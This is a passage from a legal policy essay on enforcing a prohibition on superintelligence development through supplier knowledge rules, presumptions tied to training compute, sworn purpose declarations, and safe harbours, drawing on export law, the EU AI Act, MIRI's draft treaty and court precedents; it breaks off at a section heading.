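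The most important change for a drafter is in what the supplier has to know. In May 2025, the question was whether a model would serve weapons or military intelligence. Under the November rule, it is where the customer has its headquarters, which a supplier can usually look up. BIS made a similar change when it dropped the Biden administration's control on the parameters of advanced models, which had been the basis for a red flag about cloud training (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). A rule about superintelligence couldn't avoid the question of purpose so easily, because the customer's aim makes the project unlawful.

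The term "superintelligence" would also need care, because BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a control on "super intelligence (SI) chips" when it meant ordinary AI chips.

### A rule for suppliers to superintelligence projects

A drafter could adapt the four steps to cover chips, computing time and money above a set amount, with developing superintelligence as the forbidden end use. A supplier would need a licence if it was aware of a high probability that its customer was doing this, or if the new AI department had told it so.

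Even under a permanent ban, a licence requirement would let the department decide whether sales to doubtful customers could go ahead. It would always refuse a licence for superintelligence, but it could approve a sale if it was satisfied that the project was something else, perhaps on condition that the customer accepted inspections.

Suppliers would differ in what they knew. A chip seller knows how many chips it has sold, but that number is weak evidence of the buyer's aim. A cloud provider may know roughly how a customer uses its chips. Funders probably know most, because they see pitch decks and sometimes sit on boards.

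Financial rules already contain most of what a drafter would need to cover funders. BIS's controls also apply to people who finance a transaction that breaks the regulations, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. Since January 2025, separate American rules have restricted investment in some Chinese technology companies, including those that train AI systems with more than 10^25 operations. The Treasury Department's *Knowledge* (2024) defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a fact is true and "reason to know" it. An investor who doesn't make a reasonable inquiry can therefore be liable for what the inquiry would have revealed.

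### One cloud contract

A hypothetical company that sells accounting software asks a cloud provider for 4,000 chips for 90 days. At 10^15 operations per second each, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in that time. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the contract is worth $21.6 million.

The order looks too big for the customer's business, like the bakery's order for lasers, so the provider asks what it is for. The customer says it is training a general model because general models have been beating specialised ones at financial tasks, which is plausible. The provider then notices that the customer is advertising for researchers in recursive self-improvement, and the customer explains that it wants to automate its software testing. The provider decides there is about a one-in-three chance that the customer is trying to build superintelligence. BIS's definition gives no percentage for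 a "high probability", but one in three is hardly high, so the provider records the answers and signs the contract.

In the second month, a support engineer repairs a crashed job and sees that most of the chips are running AI agents that design training methods for the next model. None of the work seems to concern accounting. The law could treat her knowledge as the provider's even if she told nobody. If she reports it, the provider has to reconsider. If the customer has no good explanation, the provider should suspend the service and apply for a licence. The department can then ask for the customer's roadmap, which the provider has never seen.

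Alternatively, the department might have had its own information, perhaps from a whistleblower, and written to the provider before the contract began. The provider would then have needed a licence even though it still estimated the chance at one in three.

### What the government gains

An AI company that deletes its own chats can't also delete its cloud provider's emails. Exporters must keep transaction records for five years, and a ban could require the same of AI companies' suppliers. Several suppliers might each notice something different about a project, and the department could combine their reports. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to chips within minutes, faster than a court could stop a training run.

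The government would also have less to prove. It could fine a supplier if it was more likely than not that the supplier had been aware of a high probability of a banned use. As section 744.4 is worded, the government wouldn't have to show that the customer ever went through with that use, because the violation is shipping without a licence. A court might never consider the customer's real aim. That makes enforcement much easier, but a supplier might pay a fine for serving a customer who had done nothing wrong.

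### Customers that suppliers would refuse

Suppliers would respond to that risk by turning away lawful customers. Under American export law, the maximum civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, which for this contract would be $43.2 million. If the provider's profit margin is 20%, it would earn $4.3 million from the contract. A provider that cared only about money would refuse the contract if it saw more than a 10% chance of the maximum penalty, even if it thought the customer was probably innocent.

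Banks have behaved this way under rules against money laundering. Many closed the accounts of money-transfer companies and charities working in war zones, since these customers brought little profit and a lot of risk. In AI, the low-profit customers would include universities and small nonprofits that study self-improving systems to make them safer. The largest developers would be less likely to lose their suppliers, because they bring in enough business to cover a supplier's cost of legal review.

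A public list of forbidden customers would reduce this problem. BIS already has an Entity List of companies that exporters generally can't supply without a licence, and it can add foreign companies that train dangerous models even if they have broken no rule. Suppliers would only have to check the list. But BIS would have to judge each developer's aim itself, so it would lose much of the benefit of having suppliers look into their customers.

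### Suppliers who would rather not know

A supplier has no duty to investigate until it sees a red flag, so it has a reason to see as little as possible. BIS warns companies against self-blinding, which means cutting off information they would normally receive. That warning probably doesn't cover a cloud provider that never sees what its customers compute, and some providers now sell encrypted computing so that they can't see it.

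Customers also have good reasons for secrecy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to AI developers and build their own models, so a developer that told its cloud provider about its next training run might be informing a competitor. A customer's refusal to explain its plans is therefore a weaker red flag in AI than in the pump trade. An EU-style duty to notify officials would help if developers could send the details directly to the department.

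BIS treats ignorance more strictly in its *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. A seller of certain chipmaking goods needs a licence if it knows the goods are going to a Chinese chip factory but doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced chips. A ban could similarly require a licence for any very large computing contract unless the supplier knew what the customer was doing. Suppliers would then have a reason to ask, to avoid the delay and paperwork of getting a licence.

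### Developers that own their data centres

The rule would be weakest against companies that need suppliers least. Google designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centres and can pay for both from its advertising revenue. It buys the chips from outside manufacturers, but they see designs and order sizes, and almost any order could be for Google's cloud business. Meta buys chips from Nvidia, which would know little about how Meta used them.

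The change-of-use clause in the November rule suggests a partial answer, since it applies to whoever has the chips. If a ban copied it, Google would need a licence before it moved chips from serving customers to a superintelligence project. Google's own knowledge would then be what mattered, and it could hardly be unaware of its plans. But the government would still have to prove that the project had the forbidden aim, using the same internal documents and records of chip use as before, without an outside supplier to provide them.

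## Presumptions and sworn declarations for large training runs

A developer that owns its data centres may be the only one who knows what its chips are for. Under a ban, any training run above a set size could therefore count as an attempt to build superintelligence unless the developer showed that the run had a permitted purpose. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption.

If only one in five of the largest projects aims at superintelligence, a presumption of that intent is wrong about the other four. The argument for the presumption is that the developer holds the evidence. A developer can produce its roadmap in an afternoon, while an investigator might need a year of subpoenas to get it.

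How much the developer has to do depends on how the presumption is worded. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally obliges the other side only to produce some evidence. If a product manager testified that the model was for programmers, the regulator would again have to persuade the judge that the developer intended to build superintelligence. Congress could go further and make the developer prove that it had a different purpose, so that a judge who couldn't choose between the two accounts would rule against the developer.

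Congress would also have to say which purposes it permits. If selling a general assistant is a permitted purpose, every leading developer can rebut the presumption, which will then mostly catch companies that can't or won't explain themselves. If it isn't, the rule comes close to banning large general models.

### The European presumption at 10^25 operations

The closest existing precedent is the EU AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, regardless of the developer's aim. Article 52 sets out the procedure.

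1. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reasons that developers can know this before training ends, because they allocate the computing power in advance.
2. The developer can contest the classification in the same notification. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, it can offer evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or show that the model has them but poses no systemic risk.
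3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The developer may ask for a reassessment six months later.

The Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some concerned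 safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. These early steps dealt with documents and safety measures, so the rebuttal procedure seems largely untested in public.

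The threshold may not last. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the European Commission hadn't committed to updating it. The Commission's undated page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the threshold is under review.

A mistaken presumption means some testing and paperwork for a European developer, but under a ban it could stop the project. A developer that had rented 4,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each would pay $240,000 for each day the chips sat idle, so it would need a quick decision.

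### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training worldwide. The rule is almost purely a cap on scale, and intent appears in only one clause. Under Article II, unauthorised work above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence, and the developer has no chance to prove otherwise. A developer with an innocent purpose has to get permission first.

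The table shows the limits. The costs are rough and assume $2.50 per chip-hour and 10^15 operations a second per chip.

| Training run | Rule | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned | More than $700,000 |
| Above 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned | More than $70,000 |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | $7,000 to $700,000 |
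| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Less than $7,000 |

The coalition's technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. Even so, the main limit is a tenth of the one in S. 5493, and 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

Because a cap on scale can't stop efficiency gains, the draft also restricts research into better training methods for general models, training spread across unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips. It bans doing, funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous of this work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

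A researcher's motive wouldn't matter under these rules, but officials would still have to judge which results "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. An American court would also have to consider free speech. The draft's closest precedent is the secrecy law on nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether that law is constitutional when it covers private research.

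Countries would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, so that inspectors could verify the limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun jobs to check that the developer had described them truthfully. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. To verify the research limits, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

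Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say the political will for an agreement doesn't exist. They acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring, although they think unrestricted development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

They also thought the plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, partly because the AI models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes it harder to assume that existing models can contribute little, and a cap on new training does little to limit the research those models do.

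### Presumptions in criminal trials

In an American criminal trial, a presumption can't relieve the prosecution of proving the accused's mental state. David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman in Montana but denied doing it "purposely or knowingly", as the charge required. The judge told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction, because jurors might have thought they had to find intent unless he disproved it. For the same reason, a judge couldn't tell jurors that the law presumes a company intends to build superintelligence if it uses more than 10^25 operations in a training run.

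Juries may still draw sensible inferences. In *Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police stopped a car and saw two large handguns in a 16-year-old girl's open handbag. New York law let the jury presume that everyone in the car possessed the guns, and the jury convicted her and the three men travelling with her. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four because the jurors had been free to reject the inference and, on those facts, it was more likely than not to be true.

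A training run's size wouldn't meet that test, since in the earlier invented example it raised the probability of a forbidden aim only from 20% to about 22%. A missing declaration might, because if half of the projects with that aim failed to file a required declaration, but only one in twenty of the others did, a failure to file would raise the probability from 20% to about 71%. A judge could probably let the jury infer the aim from the missing declaration, but the prosecution would need more evidence to convict.

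Congress could avoid the problem by defining the crime as running a large training job without a licence and making a permitted purpose a defence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a man accused of murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because this defence didn't contradict any element of the crime. The Court also warned that there are limits on shifting the burden of proof to defendants. A licence offence should survive a constitutional challenge if Congress could have banned the large runs outright.

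European law is more flexible. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that countries may use presumptions against defendants within reasonable limits that reflect what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. Amosi Salabiaku had collected a locked trunk containing 10 kg of cannabis at a Paris airport. He said he had expected a parcel of African food, but French customs law presumed that a person carrying prohibited goods was guilty of smuggling them. He lost because the French courts had weighed the evidence instead of applying the presumption automatically. With 20 years in prison at stake, a presumption about superintelligence would need to give defendants a generous chance to rebut it.

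Civil rules can use presumptions more freely because nobody goes to prison. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that presumed a miner's black lung disease came from mining if he had worked in coal mines for ten years. The mine owner could prove otherwise. The Court required only a rational connection between the two facts.

Licensing needs no presumption. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it convinces the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective.

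### What a purpose declaration would contain

An AI licensing system would need something for officials to check, and developers could supply it in a sworn declaration of purpose. The form should ask mainly about facts and approved plans, because investigators can disprove those more easily than ambitions. It might require:

- the expected number of operations, the chips, the site and the dates, with a list of any earlier models that contribute to the new one;
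- the planned products and customers, and the share of the model's running time that the company will spend on AI research;
- the test scores the company hopes to reach, and any score at which it will stop;
- which research decisions people will keep making if the model helps to build its successor;
- the roadmap, budget and board paper that approved the run;
- a statement that no director, senior manager or project leader has approved a plan for this model or its successors to exceed human performance across most domains.

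The developer would have to correct the declaration within, say, 14 days of a change of plan. A year after training, it would report how it had used the model.

The chief executive and the person leading the run should both sign the declaration, since a chief executive who signs alone can say that nobody told him the truth. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four responsibilities inside a developer: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An American rule could similarly have the manager who owns the risk sign and a separate assurance team check the answers.

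American financial reporting already works somewhat like this. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports. A knowingly false certification carries up to ten years in prison, and a wilful one up to twenty. Many executives protect themselves by making subordinates certify their own parts of the reports. Similar signatures for an AI project would help an investigator find out who knew what.

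But a signature doesn't prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

To audit the declarations, a regulator could compare each one with chip logs and the attached documents, then pick a few at random for a full inspection. Inspectors could interview the engineers separately and rerun part of the training run. Staff should also be able to read what their employer has declared, because an engineer who sees a false answer has something specific to report. The EU has parts of such a system. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a whistleblower tool and a panel of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office.

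### Prosecuting the false declaration

Under 18 USC 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. The maximum sentence is normally five years, and the statement doesn't have to be under oath.

*Abramski v. United States* (2014) shows how a required declaration can help prosecutors. Bruce Abramski bought a handgun for his uncle but stated on a federal form that he was the actual buyer. The Supreme Court upheld his convictions under the firearms laws for that false statement, although his uncle could legally own a gun. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either man meant any harm.

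Suppose an AI company declares that it will spend 10% of a new model's running time on AI research. Its logs later show 60%, and the company had planned for 60% in a memo written before the declaration. A prosecutor can prove the lie without proving what the research was for. If the company wrote the memo after the declaration, it might have honestly changed its plans, but then it should have corrected the declaration. Failing to do so could be a separate offence.

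Vague questions would spoil this advantage. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a bankrupt film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court reversed his perjury conviction because the answer wasn't literally false. A form that asks "Is this project safe?" would be nearly useless, but one that asks for a percentage is much harder to dodge.

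An executive might also refuse to sign, claiming that the answers could incriminate him. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't punish a gambler for failing to register for a gambling tax when registering would have exposed him to prosecution. A declaration for training runs should be easier to defend because it would cover every large run, and most of those are lawful. An executive who signed a false declaration could still be punished. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Court upheld a union officer's conviction for falsely swearing that he had no ties to the Communist Party, without deciding whether the government had been entitled to ask.

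The length of the prison sentence matters less if a false declaration also lets the regulator cancel the licence and seize the model, though five years may seem light for hiding a superintelligence project.

### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons stocks when they join and report on their chemical industry every year. The annual report covers, for example, any plant that makes more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. It lists the quantities and what the chemical was used for. American companies send their forms to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency.

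Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013, and inspectors spent more than a decade asking about what it had left out. The false declaration didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons again, but it gave inspectors specific claims to disprove.

An inspector can compare the thiodiglycol an ink factory bought with the ink it sold. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be to compare the chip-hours it spent serving customers with the share it had declared. That check works only after the model is running, when it may be too late to stop a dangerous one, so the declaration can't replace an inspection during training.

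### Ways around the threshold

Algorithms get more efficient, so a fixed computing threshold weakens every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 10^24 a little over two years from now. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, but a criminal limit must give people fair warning. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the Attorney General's power to ban new drugs temporarily without waiting for Congress, so a similar power over training limits might be lawful. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately, for 30 days.

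A developer might also split its work into several runs that each stay below the threshold, for example by training one model with 9 × 10^24 operations and then using its output to train a second. The rule should add up all the computing that contributes to a model. The EU's guidelines already do something like this for smaller versions of a large model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

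If all earlier training counted, a student who slightly adapted a free model would inherit the huge total of the company that trained it. An exemption for small amounts of further training, like the 10^23-operation one in MIRI's draft, would fix this. Deliberately splitting up training could be treated the way banking law treats splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank's report, which is a federal crime even if the money was legally obtained.

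Boilerplate is harder to prevent. "To develop helpful AI for businesses and consumers" is true of nearly every model, so a regulator learns nothing from it. Officials could reject forms without figures, but lawyers would then give ranges, such as 5% to 60% of running time for AI research. The regulator could treat the top of the range as the plan and inspect accordingly. Companies might also write less down so that nothing contradicted their forms.

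Small developers would find the paperwork hardest to afford. At the prices used above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. If a declaration and audit cost $100,000, they would add less than 2% to that cost. At 10^22 operations, where MIRI's draft begins to require approval, the same paperwork would cost about 14 times as much as the run. Smaller runs should therefore need only a short form.

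A presumption would also treat start-ups and universities more harshly than Google, because they have no customers to point to. A nonprofit studying how to control self-improving AI might have an excellent purpose but no sales. It should be able to rebut the presumption by accepting an inspector during training and agreeing not to use the model to build a stronger one.

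## Whether intent tests punish candour

An honest developer that declares its purpose has a reason to open its records, but a ban that depends on intent may also give it a reason to keep fewer of them.

Suppose two companies run the same programme, with the same chips and the same aim of building superintelligence. One writes down its goals, tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes its concerns. The other discusses these matters but writes nothing down. A jury convicts the first company using its own documents and acquits the second because reasonable doubt remains. In effect, the law has punished the first company for its candour, and other companies will stop producing the roadmaps, test results and warnings that inspectors, legislators and the public most need.

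Laws that depend on intent favour people who keep quiet. A drug dealer who texts about his sales is easier to convict than one who doesn't. Few people object that this punishes candour, and the public loses nothing if dealers stop texting. But it would lose a great deal if AI companies stopped writing risk reports, including companies that would never break the ban.

The kind of candour that is risky depends on the mental state the offence requires. Writing down goals is risky if the offence requires purpose, recording test results is risky if it requires knowledge, and writing down fears is risky if it requires recklessness. Under the standard in S. 5493, Anthropic's warning to investors about AI-driven acceleration would help a prosecutor more than anything a less forthcoming rival had filed.

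### The incentive in numbers

The following numbers are invented. A candid company has a 60% chance of conviction and a quiet one has a 20% chance. The penalty is 100, in arbitrary units. Candid records are worth 10 to the company, because staff who write things down make fewer mistakes and outsiders trust the company more. In the last row, a trigger based only on the size of the training run replaces the intent test, so both companies have the same chance of conviction, here 40%.

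| | Candid company | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty under the intent test | 60 | 20 |
| Benefit of candid records | 10 | 0 |
| Result under the intent test | −50 | −20 |
| Result under a trigger based on size | −30 | −40 |

Under the intent test, silence leaves a company 30 better off. Candour pays only if

benefit of candid records > (candid company's chance of conviction − quiet company's chance) × penalty

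and here the right-hand side is 40. The penalty would have to fall below 25 before candour paid. Under the trigger based on size, the right-hand side is zero, so the candid company comes out 10 ahead whatever the shared chance of conviction is.

Harsh penalties can also discourage innocent companies from keeping candid records. Suppose such records are worth 10 to an innocent company but raise its chance of a wrongful conviction from 1% to 3%. With a penalty of 100, the records add 2 to its expected penalty, so it keeps them. If the penalty is dissolution, which the company might count as a loss of 1,000, they add 20, so it stops keeping them. The law professors Hamdani and Klement make a related argument that harsh penalties on a whole firm may discourage monitoring for misconduct within professional firms.

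A trigger based on size treats candid and quiet companies alike only if a company can't avoid the ban by proving an innocent purpose. If it can, the candid company's own roadmap may defeat its defence, while the quiet company has nothing on file that contradicts its account.

### What Google taught its staff not to write

Google provides the best evidence that companies respond to legal risk in this way. In late 2008, when it faced antitrust scrutiny over an advertising deal with Yahoo, its executives sent staff a confidential memo about their communications. The Irish Times' *How Google spent 15 years creating a culture of concealment* (2024) describes the company's efforts, starting with that memo, to limit what employees wrote. Google also set many internal chats to be deleted automatically after 24 hours.

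Training slides obtained by The Markup (2020) advised Google employees to write "industry" instead of "market", "challenges" instead of "barriers to entry" and "valuable to users" instead of "network effects". One slide recommended describing an acquisition as a way "to improve our service" rather than as buying a company "before competition". The NZ Herald reported that the annual course told employees to assume that regulators would read every document and email. Google said that it was teaching staff to compete fairly and build great products instead of commenting on competitors.

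According to ABA Journal's *Google gamed attorney-client privilege, DOJ says in sanctions motion*, the Justice Department alleged that Google had since 2016 used another programme, Communicate with Care, to direct employees to add lawyers to ordinary business emails and ask them for advice. The lawyers often didn't reply, which suggests that the purpose was to make the emails look privileged.

Judge James Donato was one of three federal judges who criticised Google. In March 2023, in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, he ruled on Google's failure to keep chats. Courthouse News quotes him saying that Google had been "perfectly free" to choose any retention period for its chats, but had fallen "strikingly short" once the lawsuits began. He let the jury infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic that December. In a later order in the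 case, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, he described as "even more troubling" the evidence that employees, including the chief executive, had misused legal privilege.

Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, wrote that the company had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", as the Deccan Herald reports. He was not surprised that the case lacked the blunt messages found in the Microsoft litigation, according to Above the Law (2024). But he imposed no sanctions, because they would not "move the needle" on liability (ABA Journal). In the third case, about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", according to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. Google has denied mishandling evidence.

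Google lost all three cases, at least in part, despite these habits. But the plaintiffs could rely on its contracts and market share. A prosecutor who had to prove that a company wanted superintelligence would need blunt messages much more. Google almost certainly tried to stop its staff from writing certain words, but the record can't show what they would have written without the training, and some of them may have had no bad plans to record.

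Regulators accuse Amazon of this as well as Google. The Federal Trade Commission says that Amazon executives discussed competition on Signal, an app with disappearing messages, when they had a duty to preserve evidence. Amazon called the claim that it had destroyed information "baseless and irresponsible", according to Business Standard (2024).

### The vocabulary of AI companies

AI companies also choose their words carefully, but it is harder to show that legal risk is the reason. Dario Amodei writes of "powerful AI", and in August 2025 Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Both could sincerely think "AGI" is too vague. But OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful with the term, since its contract with Microsoft attached consequences to reaching AGI, and Elon Musk claimed in his first lawsuit, in 2024, that GPT-4 already qualified.

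During the same period, Meta and Microsoft put "superintelligence" in the names of their research teams. No law then penalised the word, so its spread fits the idea that companies avoid terms that could hurt them. It also fits the simpler idea that they copy each other. Companies kept using the word after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, but the bill had little chance of passing, so this is little evidence of how they would behave under a ban.

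### Arlen's argument about monitoring

Removing intent from the offence doesn't entirely solve the problem. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that corporate liability can discourage a company from looking for its employees' crimes. This applies even under strict liability, where nobody has to prove what the company's managers wanted.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a company that can choose whether to monitor its staff. Without monitoring, employees commit five offences and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, employees commit only three offences, but the government has a one in two chance of detecting each, partly because it can demand the company's own records. The company then expects to pay one and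 a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the company worse off. A bigger fine doesn't help, because it raises the expected fines in the same proportion with or without monitoring.

Arlen and Kraakman note a real case in which the government investigated Princeton Newport, an investment firm, partly with the firm's own recordings of its traders' phone calls.

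Testing an AI model is a kind of monitoring. If a ban made companies strictly liable for any model that could automate AI research, a company that tested carefully would produce the evidence used to convict it, while a careless one might escape conviction. Arlen's argument applies less to a limit on computing power, because an inspector can estimate chip use from suppliers and electricity bills without much help from the developer's own monitoring.

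Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to set high penalties and reduce them greatly for companies that monitor, investigate and report, while leaving even those companies with substantial liability. They prefer this to making a company liable only when it fails to monitor properly. Under that rule, good records would protect the company, but courts would have to know how much monitoring was enough, and a company that met the standard would pay nothing for the harm it caused.

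The reductions have to be large. Arlen and Kraakman point out that if reporting an offence only halves the fine, a company gains by reporting only if it would otherwise have at least a 50% chance of being caught. The quiet company in the table has a 20% chance of conviction, so it would confess only if the law cut its penalty by more than 80%. Arlen and Kraakman also criticised the federal sentencing guidelines for denying credit for monitoring when senior managers had committed the offence. The Sentencing Commission has since relaxed that rule for some companies. The rule would matter a great deal under a superintelligence ban, because senior managers usually set a company's aims.

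Despite this, Arlen strongly favours keeping corporate criminal liability, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

### Raising the cost of silence

One reply to the candour objection is that nobody can run a large project without written plans. Google argued in its own defence that its lost chats didn't matter because it had handed over a "massive corpus" of emails, presentations and strategy documents (Edelman, *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*). A developer that spends billions of dollars on chips likewise needs budgets, schedules and technical specifications. Researchers who direct AI agents also have to give them instructions, which usually leave a written record, so automating research may produce more evidence of what it was meant to achieve.

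This reply holds for proving what a company did, though much less well for proving why. A schedule can show that AI agents spent 60% of their time designing the next model, but staff who have had training like Google's will describe the goal as "research productivity".

Courts can presume that evidence a company destroyed was unfavourable, but a company that never wrote its plans down has destroyed nothing. The presumption therefore helps only if the law requires companies to keep records, which should include the board's reasons for approving a large training run as well as logs of chip use.

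Whistleblower rewards work better against a company that keeps few records, because its staff know things that its files don't contain. Hundreds of researchers can't easily work towards superintelligence without some of them realising it. The company can respond by telling fewer people, but that would slow its research. A witness without documents is also easier to attack in court. Rewards make every internal record more likely to reach the government, so on their own they might lead a cautious company to write down even less.

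Mandatory disclosure partly removes a developer's choice between candour and silence. Senate bill S. 2938 would make developers give the government internal materials such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket, so a developer couldn't avoid the duty by saying less about its aims. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and forbids materially false statements about those risks.

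Disclosure rules work well for facts that an inspector can check, but less well for frank opinions. A company required to describe its fears can publish several pages that its lawyers have made harmless, and regulators cannot easily prove that its researchers were more worried than that. Anthropic's filing for its share sale is a partial counterexample, since the threat of investor lawsuits helped produce some specific and alarming warnings.

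### Safe harbours for safety documents

A safe harbour makes candour less dangerous. American law does this in several fields. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops an accident victim from using a later repair to prove that the owner was negligent, so that owners aren't afraid to fix things. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

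Environmental law offers two models. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had given companies some form of privilege over their own environmental audits, according to Arlen and Kraakman. The federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to offer blanket immunity, but said it would generally reduce penalties and not recommend prosecution if a company found a violation through an audit, disclosed it, corrected it promptly and cooperated.

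The federal model suits AI better, because a privilege invites companies to hide ordinary plans under a protected label. The Communicate with Care allegations show how that might work with lawyers, and "safety research" would be an even more convenient label. Research on using AI to make AI safe can require the same abilities as research on using AI to improve AI. A safe harbour for all safety research would therefore protect much of what the ban is meant to stop.

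A drafter could protect particular documents instead, such as a risk report or test results that the company files with the regulator within a fixed time. Prosecutors couldn't use the filing to prove the company's purpose or its awareness of a risk. They could still use evidence from elsewhere, including the roadmap, and the regulator could use the filing to stop a training run at once.

The difficult case is a company that files an accurate warning and then ignores it. Under a recklessness standard, that warning is the best evidence against its executives, and a safe harbour that always excluded it would protect the people the offence is aimed at. The protection should therefore lapse if the company carries on without taking the precautions it recommended. Companies might then recommend very little, so an outside evaluator or the regulator should have to approve the precautions.

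With that condition, safe harbours and mandatory records probably answer the objection better together than either does alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe harbour lowers the candid company's chance of conviction from 60% to 45%, while required records and whistleblower rewards raise the quiet company's from 20% to 40%. The gap shrinks to five points. If the penalty is 100, candour then adds 5 to the company's expected penalty, less than the 10 its records are worth, so it keeps writing them. Either change alone would leave a gap of at least 20 points, and the company would still do better to stay quiet. With a penalty of 1,000, even the five-point gap would add 50 to the expected penalty, and the candid company would go quiet again.

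## A worked case: two developers, one open and one quiet

An investigator comparing a candid company with a quiet one doesn't know at the start whether either is aiming at superintelligence. She has to infer it from the evidence.

Suppose developers A and B run the same training programme. Each trains a general model with 3 × 10^25 operations, sells it to businesses, and uses half of its research computing power to automate AI research. A states on its website that its mission is to build superintelligence, and its internal roadmap ends with a system that outperforms people in most fields. B promises useful software on its website. Under subpoena, B hands over budgets and schedules, but no roadmap beyond its next product.

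All the numbers in this case are illustrative, because nobody has the data to measure real ones.

### Turning evidence into odds

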